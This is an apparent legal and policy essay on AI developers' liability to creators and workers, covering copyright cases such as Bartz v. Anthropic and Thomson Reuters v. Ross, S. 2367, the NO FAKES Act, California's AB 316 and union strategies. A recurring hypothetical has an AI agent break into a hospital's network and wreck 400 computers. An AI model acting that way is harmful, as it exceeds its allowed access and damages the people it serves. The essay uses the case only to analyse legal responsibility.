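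In October 2026 both sides told the court they expected the first payments to go out in the week of 23 November, according to *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026), a page on PayAuthors, which tracks AI copyright cases. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, gave the same date and put the first instalment at about 70% of each award. Authors get the rest after Anthropic's last payment into the fund. Two law firms are appealing to the Ninth Circuit, but only because the judge left them out of the lawyers' fees, Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports.

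A book qualified for the class only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and its owner had registered its copyright within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. Alsup had found that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Many were duplicates, but the registration rule also excluded authors whose books Anthropic had taken. Several Italian publishers were among those who asked Martínez-Olguín to widen the class or the list of works. She refused, though anyone whose book isn't on the list can still sue separately.

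The settlement is not payment for training, although the Associated Press (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay authors after using pirated copies to train Claude. Anthropic told the court that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially, and Alsup had already found training on purchased books to be fair use. His ruling leaves developers a cheap way to comply. If a second-hand copy of each book costs $10, a developer could buy all 482,460 for less than $5 million, scan them and train on them. The authors would earn no royalties from those sales.

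Class members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying, but they can still sue over what Claude produces and over anything the company did from 25 August 2025. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. Some objectors asked Judge Martínez-Olguín to make Claude credit its sources, to order models deleted or to stop Anthropic from training on scanned books, but the judge replied that the settlement could not provide any of these. *Bartz* has so far offered very little to writers who don't want a model trained on their work at any price.

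### Whether competition from AI counts as harm

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same district, also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including Ta-Nehisi Coates and Junot Díaz, had sued over the books Meta used to train Llama. Chhabria found Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, but they had put no evidence of it in the record, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026).

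A model might harm the market for a book by reproducing so much of it that people stop buying it, but nobody in the case could get Llama to do that. Losing the licence fee that the developer would otherwise have paid might also count as market harm. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular, since the developer owes a fee only if the copying wasn't fair use.

Chhabria took a third theory, market dilution, much more seriously. A model trained on romance novels can help people write thousands of new ones, and a reader who buys one of those may not buy one of the originals, even if no sentence in the two books is similar. He thought this theory could defeat fair use in many cases, but the thirteen authors had barely argued it. Another group might win under the same law with sales figures, for instance comparing genres where AI-written books are common with genres where they are rare.

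Alsup had dismissed the same idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well could lead to competing books. Chhabria replied that no pupil can produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. His point seems right as economics, because a large number of substitutes can lower an author's income far more than one new rival. It is less clear whether copyright should protect her from that, since it normally lets anyone compete with an author using the same genre and ideas, as long as they don't copy her words.

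Dilution is also the part of copyright law closest to the complaint of displaced workers. The novelist, like the billing clerk in the hospital example, loses income to a machine, but she has a claim because the developer copied her books to build it.

The theory was still unsettled in September 2026, according to Law360's *IP Notebook*. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* and MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) report that the thirteen authors asked Chhabria in June to let them appeal, arguing that judges had already given different answers. If the Ninth Circuit took the case, its answer would bind the California trial judges hearing many of the largest suits.

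### The first appeals court ruling

So far one federal appeals court has decided whether AI training can be fair use, and it ruled for the copyright owner, Thomson Reuters. The defendant, Ross Intelligence, built an AI search engine for lawyers that competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. A contractor for Ross wrote about 25,000 training memos, using thousands of headnotes to frame the legal questions.

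On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that Ross had infringed copyright. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The ruling concerned 2,243 Westlaw headnotes that the trial judge had found Ross must have copied. Ross's product showed its users only passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns, and never the headnotes. The court still found the use "minimally transformative at best", as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports, because Ross used Westlaw's material to build a rival to Westlaw. Creators can cite this against any developer who says that copying during training is harmless if the finished product doesn't display the work.

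The ruling binds trial courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, and its facts were unusually favorable to the copyright owner. Ross advertised directly against Westlaw, and some law firms switched to Ross. A general-purpose chatbot competes less directly with a novelist. Montgomery-Reeves also noted that Ross's system was not generative; it retrieved existing text and wrote nothing new. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning applies more broadly. Copyright lawyers expect other courts to test that reasoning soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

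A few months earlier, in April, the same appeals court found that a company called UpCodes had probably made fair use of copyrighted technical standards. Robertson (2026) wrote in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies* that the decision might help AI companies, though they could find it hard to apply. Together, the two rulings suggest that this court cares a good deal about what the copier is making and for whom.

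The next important decision may come in the music publishers' case against Anthropic. Universal, Concord and ABKCO have asked Judge Lee, in California, to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's answers (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic says that the training was fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). At a hearing in October 2026, Judge Lee seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing, she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which outputs were in dispute (Law360, *'I Can't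 Get An Answer'*).

The publishers have brought a second, much larger suit. Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* puts it at $3 billion, equal to $150,000 for each of 20,000 songs. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that in November 2026 a judge dismissed the claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint.

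The federal government has taken the developers' side. Giella (2026) reports in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that the Justice Department filed a brief in September supporting OpenAI's fair use defence. The White House also believes that training on copyrighted material is legal. It has asked Congress to leave the question to the courts, which don't have to follow the administration's view.

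### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Congress could also create a new claim that doesn't depend on copyright law. In July 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2367, the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), which would create a federal tort for using a person's data or creative work without consent. Hawley had just held a hearing on AI training, where the novelist David Baldacci said it felt as if someone had stolen everything he had ever created. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025), published by his office, Hawley complains that creators have "zero recourse".

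Under the bill, anyone who uses, collects, sells or otherwise exploits an individual's "covered data" without that individual's "express, prior consent" is liable, even if they took care. Covered data includes copyrighted material that the individual generated, whether or not it was registered, and personal information such as browsing history, location and biometric data. The bill specifically names two uses, training a generative AI system and generating content that imitates or substantially derives from someone's data. A company that helps another do these things is also liable.

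The developer would have to prove consent. Consent would count only if the person gave it freely, in advance and for the specific use. A website couldn't require consent as a condition of service unless it needed the data to provide that service. If a platform wanted to pass a photographer's pictures to an AI developer, it would have to name the developer in a notice separate from its terms of service, and a link to a privacy policy wouldn't be enough.

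A successful claimant would get the largest of three sums: actual damages, three times the profits from the use of that person's data, or $1,000. A court could also award punitive damages and legal costs, and grant an injunction. The profits option may be worth little. If a model made $1 billion in profit and 10 million people had contributed equally to it, each person's share would be $100, or $300 after trebling, which is less than the $1,000 minimum. A developer running at a loss may have no profits to treble.

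Many websites' terms require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one person at a time. For these claims, the bill would make such terms and promises not to join a class action unenforceable if people agreed to them before the dispute arose. It makes an exception for arbitration clauses in union contracts. States could keep or pass laws that give people more protection.

| | Copyright suit | S. 2367 |
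|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | The owner, including a company | An individual |
| Registration | Needed to sue over an American work, and needed early for statutory damages | Not needed |
| Fair use | A complete defence | Not mentioned |
| Minimum award | Usually $750 for each work | $1,000 for each person |
| Punitive damages | Generally unavailable, though wilful infringement raises the maximum | Available |

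At the S. 2367 minimum of $1,000 each, one million successful claimants would cost a developer $1 billion. That is less than Anthropic's settlement, but the number of possible claimants is far larger. If 100 million people could show that a developer had trained on something they wrote online, the minimum would be $100 billion before any punitive damages. The bill helps people who have produced little work more than it helps prolific authors. A novelist with 20 registered books could recover at least $15,000 under copyright law, if she could defeat the fair use defence, and at least $1,000 under S. 2367.

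People would still have to prove that the developer used their data, and the bill doesn't require developers to disclose what they trained on. Some claimants would also have trouble in federal court, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that plaintiffs there need a concrete injury even if Congress has provided for damages. The bill partly avoids this problem by also letting people sue in state courts. It doesn't explicitly cover past training, and courts normally presume that a new law applies only to later conduct, but claimants could argue that a developer "uses" their work again each time it sells access to an older model.

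Film studios, record labels and publishers probably couldn't bring these claims. The bill uses "person" for those it makes liable and "individual" for those who can sue, and the Supreme Court held in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012) that "individual" in a federal statute ordinarily means a human being. These companies could still bring copyright claims.

The wording may also give creators some power against the companies they work for. It protects material "generated by an individual" and doesn't require the individual to own the copyright. A screenwriter whose script belongs to a studio could argue that the developer needs the writer's consent as well as the studio's licence. The studio would reply that the script is no longer the writer's data, and the text doesn't settle which is right.

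The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. It lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, though the sponsors could introduce it again. A draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act also deals with liability for training.

### The case against, and how creators answer it

Fair use protects many people besides AI developers. S. 2367 applies to anyone who uses covered data commercially, and training is only one of the uses it lists. Read literally, the bill would require a critic who quotes a novel in a paid review to get the novelist's permission, and a biographer to get the subject's. Search engines would need consent from everyone whose pages they index. The Supreme Court said in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003) that fair use helps reconcile copyright with free speech, so a law that omits it would face a serious constitutional challenge.

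The sponsors present the bill as a remedy against technology companies, and an amendment could limit it to AI training and imitation. That would protect critics and biographers, but it would still reverse the result in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* for living creators, which is the purpose of the bill. Opponents who believe training is fair use would object to the narrower version too.

Writers disagree about how far copyright should reach. The Authors Guild helped find class members for the *Bartz* settlement and welcomed the result. Another writers' organisation, Authors Alliance, criticised the ruling against Ross. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that nobody can own the wording of an idea when there are only a few ways to express it. There are few accurate ways to summarise a point of law in a sentence or two, and if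 a company can own those sentences, other people may find it harder to explain the law or build tools that search it. Montgomery-Reeves answered that Westlaw's editors chose which point to make, what facts to include and how to put it, and that these choices were creative enough for copyright.

Ross also argued that its product "radically promoted scientific progress" and widened access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Ross told the court that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security because the government relies on AI models. These are reasons to want AI models to exist, but they don't show that the people who supplied the training material should go unpaid, any more than a hospital's usefulness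 entitles it to free electricity. Developers have a better argument about cost, since a model may need text from millions of people, and finding and negotiating with each of them could cost more than their work is worth. Giella mentions that one option for Congress is collective licensing, in which one body negotiates for many owners.

The cost of liability falls hardest on small developers. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, Ross closed its platform in 2021, five years before the appeals court ruled, blaming the expense of the lawsuit. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion and kept growing. S. 2367 has no exemption for start-ups or universities, so a laboratory that trained a model on posts by 100,000 people would risk at least $100 million. Established developers could more easily pay for consent, and the law might protect them from new competitors.

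Thomson Reuters replies that nobody can use its content without its consent. Ross is a weak example of a developer with no alternative, because it had about ten million judicial opinions that it could use freely. The people who wrote its training memos used the headnotes because they were "an easy way" to frame questions, and Ross could have paid lawyers to write the questions from the opinions instead. But a small company training a general language model can't write its own substitute for the internet. A lower minimum or an exemption for research would help, though creators might then find a large developer using models trained by an exempt laboratory.

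S. 2367 would let a single person who never consented ask a court for an injunction to stop a company from using a model trained on the work of millions. Judges can refuse an injunction that would do more harm than good, and most probably would. But the possibility of one would still let a few holdouts demand far more than their work contributed. Creators who object to training on principle would see the right to seek an injunction as a strength of the bill, because it would give them some control over their work in addition to compensation.

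Some of the money would also go to companies instead of the people who made the work. Publishers share in the *Bartz* settlement, and two class members objected that the process for resolving disputes between authors and publishers would favour publishers. Martínez-Olguín overruled the objections after reviewing the credentials of the official in charge of the process. Publishers also brought the $3 billion music case. Individual creators who sue alone often do worse. In August 2026 a judge dismissed a Los Angeles 3D artist's proposed class action against Meta but allowed the artist to try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

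The Authors Guild can answer that the settlement reached authors who could not have afforded to sue Anthropic alone, and left their other claims intact. S. 2367 goes further by giving individuals the right to sue and making developers pay the legal costs of those who win. In practice, creators would still depend on class actions, since few lawyers would take a $1,000 case for one illustrator.

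## What liability can and cannot do for displaced workers

A worker who loses a job to AI usually can't sue the developer, because competition is lawful even when it ruins someone. English judges took this view as early as 1410, when two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival whose new school had forced them to cut their fees from 40 pence a quarter to 12. The judges accepted that the schoolmasters had lost money, but held that the rival had done them no legal wrong. American courts still follow this rule, except when a competitor uses fraud or threats, or persuades a customer to break a contract. A developer does none of these things by selling an employer a cheaper way to process bills.

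Even a careless developer would seldom owe anyone lost wages. Suppose the hospital sends its billing clerks home without pay for two weeks while it replaces the 400 computers the AI agent wrecked. If the developer was negligent, the hospital can recover the price of the computers, but the clerks can't recover their wages, which are pure economic loss. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that had lost many of their customers when a gas leak at Aliso Canyon in Los Angeles drove thousands of residents out of their homes. The court held that the gas company owed the businesses nothing for lost income alone. Judges fear that without such a limit a single accident could produce an endless chain of claims.

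The economic argument for liability is weaker here too. Say a video-game studio pays a voice actor $1,000 for a recording session, then switches to a synthetic voice that costs $100. The actor loses $1,000, but the studio saves $900 and the developer earns $100. Other people gain what the actor loses, whereas nobody gains when an agent destroys a computer. A developer that had to repay the actor would need to charge at least $1,100 for the voice, and no studio would pay that to replace a $1,000 session. Liability for lost wages would therefore effectively ban most labour-saving software. There are still good reasons to support people who lose their work, whether or not anyone has wronged them, since they lose income and long unemployment can damage their health and the towns they live in.

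### A voice actor's claims

Whether a voice actor can sue over a synthetic replacement depends on what the synthetic voice sounds like and how the developer made it. If it doesn't sound like any particular person, the actor has no claim, even if the studio stops hiring human actors.

If a synthetic voice sounds like a particular voice actor, he may have a claim under his state's right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court held that an advertising agency committed a tort when it hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler in a car commercial. But the ruling protected a distinctive and widely known voice, and few voice actors are famous. Some states protect more people. Tennessee's ELVIS Act covers everyone's voice, and in *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025) a federal judge in New York let two working voice actors sue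 a company that had allegedly sold clones of their voices. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, calls the state laws a patchwork.

The actor might have a copyright claim if the developer trained its model on recordings he owns. Copyright protects a recording but not the voice on it, and federal law allows anyone to make a new recording that sounds the same. A studio that paid for a session usually owns the recording, so it can sue the developer or sell it a licence. The actor has no say unless his contract gives him one. He probably owns the demo reel he made at home, though the developer could plead fair use. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give him a separate claim for training without his consent, perhaps even over recordings a studio owns.

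| The synthetic voice | The actor's claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds like nobody in particular | None | Competition is lawful |
| Imitates the actor | Right of publicity | State laws differ, and some protect only well-known voices |
| Comes from a model trained on his recordings | Copyright, if he owns them | Fair use, and the studio's ownership of most sessions |

He could lose the same $40,000 a year in all three cases. A union that wants to defend his job in court therefore has to find something the developer or studio took from him. The AFL-CIO's *AI in the Workplace* argues that requiring consent and payment for training would protect creative workers' wages, health care, pensions and future jobs.

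This approach works less well for people whose work leaves no recognisable trace. The AFL-CIO complains that employers collect data on their workers and feed it into AI systems, so a billing clerk may have helped to train the agent that replaced her. She has no copyright in her keystrokes. Her employer owns the reports she wrote, though the Hawley-Blumenthal bill might still give her a claim over them.

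### The NO FAKES Act

Digital copies of actors were a main issue in the 2023 actors' strike. Negotiators for SAG-AFTRA said the studios wanted to use actors' likenesses forever and to replace union members, especially background actors, with digital copies. The studios denied this. *No Fakes Act*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that the two sides agreed in November 2023 on rules requiring consent and payment for digital replicas.

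That agreement binds only the companies that signed it. The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would give everyone in the country a federal right to control digital replicas of their own voice and appearance. It defines a digital replica as a new, highly realistic, computer-generated representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person. Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the current version in May 2026.

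People could license this right but not sell it during their lifetime. A licence from a living adult could last at most 10 years and would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of how the company would use the replica, so a studio couldn't get permanent rights through a contract for one day's work. These limits wouldn't apply where a union contract covers replicas, which leaves SAG-AFTRA free to negotiate its own terms. The bill also wouldn't undo contracts actors have already signed.

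The bill would make it unlawful to publish or distribute an unauthorised replica of a person. It would also be unlawful to offer a tool for copying specific people without authorisation, if the tool is mainly designed or advertised for that purpose or has little other commercial use. The bill doesn't mention training, and it would protect the providers of all other tools from liability for replicas that their customers make.

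If the studio fed the actor's old recordings into a general-purpose voice model and put the clone in a game, the actor could sue the studio under the bill, but not the model's developer. The bill therefore mainly targets deployers, which may help explain its unusual list of supporters. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) lists the AFL-CIO, SAG-AFTRA and the National Association of Voice Actors, but also Disney, the three largest record companies and OpenAI. The record companies would gain their own right to sue over replicas of artists signed exclusively to them.

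The actor would have to show that the studio knew the replica was unauthorised, or deliberately avoided finding out. A studio that bought the voice from a supplier in good faith would owe nothing if it withdrew the voice once it learned the replica was unauthorised. Online platforms would become liable for what their users upload only after receiving a formal notice or a court order. If the actor won, he could choose either the sums in this table or his actual losses plus the defendant's profits from the replica.

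| Defendant | For each work containing a replica | For each tool made to copy specific people |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| A company that isn't an online service | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| An online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| An online service that didn't | $5,000 for each copy or showing, up to $750,000 | $750,000 |

A studio that cloned the actor's voice for three games would owe him at least $75,000, however much dialogue the clone spoke. The court would also make the studio pay his reasonable legal fees. It could order the studio to stop, and could add punitive damages if the studio had acted knowingly. An ordinary performer could afford to bring such a case, but can seldom afford a copyright suit over a few recordings.

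But the bill would do little to stop a studio from replacing actors with voices that nobody recognises. A developer could blend a hundred performers into a voice that sounds like none of them. The Judiciary Committee also added a defence for a "purely coincidental" resemblance to someone who hasn't achieved public recognition. A disclaimer alone wouldn't prove coincidence, but little-known voice actors, who are probably the easiest to replace, would still have weaker protection than stars. A studio could also license one star's voice for every part in a game and dismiss the rest of the cast.

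The committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. On 30 September Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he was worried about free speech, including satire from sites such as The Onion and the AI-generated images that President Trump posts. Coons replied that the bill was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". An effort to fold it into a wider package on state AI laws and children's online safety had already stalled. A companion bill is before the House, but both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress acts first.

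Cruz's example is not the best one, because the bill exempts satire and parody along with news reporting and criticism. The bigger danger to free speech would come from platforms, which could avoid liability by taking down whatever someone complained about, before any court reviewed it. The person who posted it would then have to send a counter-notice signed in person before a notary, and might wait at least two weeks to see the post restored. The bill does set a penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false complaint, which should discourage some abuse.

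### AB 316

California's AB 316 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming the AI itself, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. In the hospital's case, neither the developer nor the debt-collection firm could argue in its defense that the agent had decided on its own to break in.

Both defendants could still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the break-in, or that the other was more to blame. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill because they feared it would keep evidence for such arguments out of court, but the final text expressly allows that evidence. This leaves defendants a good deal of room to contest liability, because a court may find it hard to separate "nobody could have predicted what the agent would do" from "the agent did it by itself".

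The law also forbids an argument that had apparently never worked. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had used it successfully, and cites Air Canada as an example of a failed attempt. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada called the chatbot a "separate legal entity", but a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. The law ensures that California courts will also reject the argument, which no existing statute addressed, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

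Two children's safety groups sponsored the bill. Many unions supported it, including the California Federation of Labor Unions, the state's Teamsters, the California Nurses Association, and unions of machinists, transit workers, hotel workers and grocery workers. The Assembly approved the final version 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. No court appears to have published a ruling that applies it.

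AB 316 wouldn't help the billing clerk, because it creates no new claims. It is more useful to workers harmed by an unlawful use of AI. LCW's *AB 316* (2025), a law firm's note, warns public employers that they may be liable for discrimination against employees and job applicants. A hospital that used a program to screen applicants couldn't excuse a biased result by saying that the program made the choice.

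Legislators also wrote discrimination law to compensate people for lost pay, even without physical injury. It sometimes applies to developers as well as employers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who had applied for more than 100 jobs alleges that Workday's screening software rejected him because of his race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent.

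Injured workers have an even stronger reason to want developers to be liable. Under workers' compensation, the employer's insurance pays an injured worker's medical bills and part of his lost wages, regardless of fault. In return, the worker normally can't sue his employer for negligence, though he can still sue the maker of the machine that hurt him. If an AI-controlled forklift crushes a warehouse worker's foot, suing the developer or the manufacturer may be his only way to recover all his lost earnings, or anything for his pain.

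### The Workers First Initiative

The AFL-CIO, which represents 63 unions and nearly 15 million workers, set out its position on AI in October 2025, when it launched the Workers First Initiative on AI. It describes the initiative as a blueprint for employers and legislators. *AFL-CIO AI Plan Lays Out Worker-Centered Approach To Tech* (Brill, 2025) reports that the plan also addresses AI developers.

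One of its eight principles calls for liability, with strong accountability and enforcement against "AI companies and employers that harm workers". The "significant financial penalties" it proposes are meant partly to compensate people and partly to encourage companies to build and use safer systems. Encouraging safety is also Weil's reason for wanting developers to pay. The principle says that harmful "AI systems" must be held liable, which can't be meant literally, since software has no money and can't be sued.

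The AFL-CIO leaves open the main legal choices, including whether a developer should pay only when it has been careless and whether workers should be able to sue for themselves. The second choice matters because penalties often go to the government, while damages go to the person who was hurt.

The principles are more specific about the harms. They describe employers who use AI to punish workers for taking bathroom breaks, push them to work at an unsafe pace and detect talk of forming a union. They also cover discrimination in hiring and the copying of creative workers' voices and likenesses. In testimony to a House committee, Steffens quoted a school bus driver who said that cameras installed to protect children now record the drivers at all times, even when parked and on a break. The driver said managers use the footage in personnel matters.

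For people who lose their jobs, the same document proposes advance notice, income support, retraining and a chance to bargain. It never suggests that a developer should pay their lost wages. Although displacement may well be labour's largest fear about AI, unions' interest in liability mostly concerns injury, surveillance, discrimination and copying. Performers are the main exception. A studio can replace an actor by copying him, so a law against such copying also protects his job.

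Unions also care about liability because they don't want to lose the legal claims they already have. The AFL-CIO objects to efforts in Congress and the White House to shield the AI industry from lawsuits. Some of its leaders also share the fears of catastrophic-risk advocates. Lorena Gonzalez, who heads its California federation, called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". Some unions have backed safety initiatives such as SB 1047 and the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

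### What unions use instead

A union contract can make the loss of work a legal wrong, which tort law doesn't do. Suppose SAG-AFTRA's contract required a game studio to hire a human for every speaking part. If the studio instead used a synthetic voice that didn't sound like any real person, the union could bring a claim for breach of contract, probably before an arbitrator, and the actor who lost the part could recover the pay he would have earned. The studio would owe the money, not the AI developer, because the developer never signed the contract.

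Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's executive director, said in March 2026 that bargaining had been "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). The record partly supports him. Actors won rules on consent and payment in 2023, while the NO FAKES Act still hasn't passed. But they had to strike to get those rules, and video-game performers later struck for almost 11 months before winning their own protections. Both sets of protections mostly govern the copying of performers, and a contract that guarantees human jobs would be much harder to win. Only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, so most people whom AI might replace have no union contract.

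Layoff notice requirements cover many more people. Under the federal WARN Act of 1988, employers with at least 100 workers must generally give 60 days' notice before closing a site or carrying out a mass layoff. Workers can sue an employer that fails to give notice, and they don't have to prove that it was careless or that AI caused the layoff. They can usually recover at most 60 days' pay and benefits, which would include about $8,600 in wages for a clerk who earns $1,000 a week. An employer that lets its clerks go a few at a time may owe them nothing, and the law doesn't cover freelancers such as voice actors. The AFL-CIO wants notice of cuts to "job functions" as well as jobs, which could warn the clerk when her employer first moves part of her work to an AI system.

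The AFL-CIO proposes limits on automated management that would apply while people still have their jobs. Employers would have to tell workers what data they collect and get their consent, and a human would have to review every automated decision. Workers could appeal decisions about pay, scheduling, discipline and firing. A nurse could override an AI system's instruction without being punished. These rules would help a clerk whom a program has marked for dismissal because she works too slowly, but they would do much less for one whose employer no longer needs clerks. If enforced, they might also prevent injuries that liability would only compensate afterwards.

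SAG-AFTRA's proposed tax on AI characters targets displacement more directly. Bloomberg Law reported the proposal while the union was negotiating a new contract with the Hollywood studios to replace one due to expire in June 2026. The tax could apply even where an actor has no legal claim, because nobody would have to prove that a synthetic performer resembled a real one or that a developer had trained on anyone's recordings.

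How much the tax would help the actor depends on the rate. In the earlier example, the synthetic voice saves the studio $900 a session. A charge of $900 would remove the saving and might keep the actor in work, but if it did, it would raise very little money. A charge of $200 would still leave the studio $700 better off using the machine. The actor would lose the job, though the money could pay for retraining or go into a health and pension fund. The union would also have to define what it was taxing. One AI-generated lead is easy to count, but a battle scene with 5,000 AI-generated soldiers might count as 5,000 performers, or as none, since a studio could have created the same crowd with ordinary visual effects 20 years ago.

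## Where the liability designs conflict

A novelist, a voice actor and a hospital could each have a reason to sue the developer of the same AI model, but their claims would differ in almost every part. This table compares current copyright law with two proposals, the NO FAKES Act and the Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm.

| | Copyright law | NO FAKES Act | Catastrophic harm bill |
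|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong | Copying a work without permission | Publishing a replica of someone's voice or appearance without consent, or offering a tool made for that | Causing mass injury or damage |
| When liability arises | When the developer copies the work for training | When someone publishes the replica or offers the tool | When the accident happens |
| Fault | Not needed, though wilful infringement costs more | The defendant knew, or avoided finding out | Not needed |
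| Who can sue | The copyright owner, often a company | The person copied, and sometimes a record company | The people harmed, alone or as a class |
| Developers covered | Any size | Any size | Only those that train the largest models |
| Remedy | Usually $750 to $150,000 a work, or losses and profits, and an injunction | $5,000 to $750,000, or losses and profits, and an injunction | Compensation |

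Most displaced workers have no column because they have no claim.

A developer can be liable for copyright infringement before it releases a model. If it trains a model on pirated books and never releases it because it is too dangerous, it still owes the writers for the copies but has no accident victims to compensate. Another developer that licenses every book and then releases its model untested owes the writers only their fee, but it could owe billions to people the model harms.

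Some of the differences are harmless. For example, a legislature could require proof of knowledge for a cloned voice and no proof of fault for a catastrophe. Agreeing on which developers to cover is harder. Image and music generators usually need far less computing than the catastrophic harm bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so using that threshold in a creators' bill would probably exempt many of the companies that illustrators and musicians most want to sue.

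Without a threshold, a creators' bill covers very small developers. This was one reason the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to California's AB 412, a bill on training records. It warned that the bill would reach "far beyond the large AI companies we read about in the headlines". The last version exempted noncommercial university research and models trained entirely on free public datasets, or entirely on works the developer owned or had licensed for training. But a two-person start-up would have had the same duties as Google if it scraped registered photographs without a licence, kept the dataset private and sold the resulting model.

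### Different evidence

The novelist needs to know which books the developer copied, while the hospital needs to know whether the developer tested its model's ability to break into computer systems, what the tests found, and what the agent did on the hospital's network. The records that would help one wouldn't help the other.

Either of them can demand documents after filing a lawsuit. For creators, that is currently the only way to find out whether a developer used a particular work, and many artists can't afford to sue, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 412, *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026). California already requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but only a high-level one. Three bills would give creators more information.

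| Bill | What the developer would disclose | Penalty for not disclosing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 412 (California) | A list of the requester's registered works in the training data, within 30 days | $1,000 a day or actual damages, after a warning | Died in a state Senate committee |
| TRAIN Act (federal) | Copies of the requester's works used in training, or records that identify them | The court presumes that the developer copied the work | Pending in Congress |
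| CLEAR Act (federal) | A summary of each registered work in the training data, for a public database | At least $5,000 for each missing notice, up to $2.5 million a year, and an injunction | Pending in Congress |

Under AB 412, a copyright owner would have sent proof of identity and registration numbers through the developer's website. The bill's last version, the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025), would have required developers to search for near-copies as well as exact ones, so a cropped photograph would still have counted. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, said at a hearing that it wouldn't change copyright law or make developers pay copyright owners, according to a transcript published by CalMatters.

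A developer could have ignored every request until someone threatened to sue and still avoided the daily penalty. A developer that answered 90 days late could have owed $90,000, but the owner had to give 30 days' notice before suing, and a developer that answered within those 30 days would have owed nothing.

Business groups argued that AB 412 would let thousands of people bring claims, because anyone who comments on a web page owns a copyright. This objection was weak because the bill covered only works registered with the Copyright Office and some old sound recordings. Their concern about honest mistakes was stronger, since matching billions of files to registered owners is difficult and a developer could have owed damages for an incomplete list. They also argued that the existing summary law made the bill unnecessary. Safety advocates could meet the same response if a legislature requires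 one kind of disclosure and considers the subject closed.

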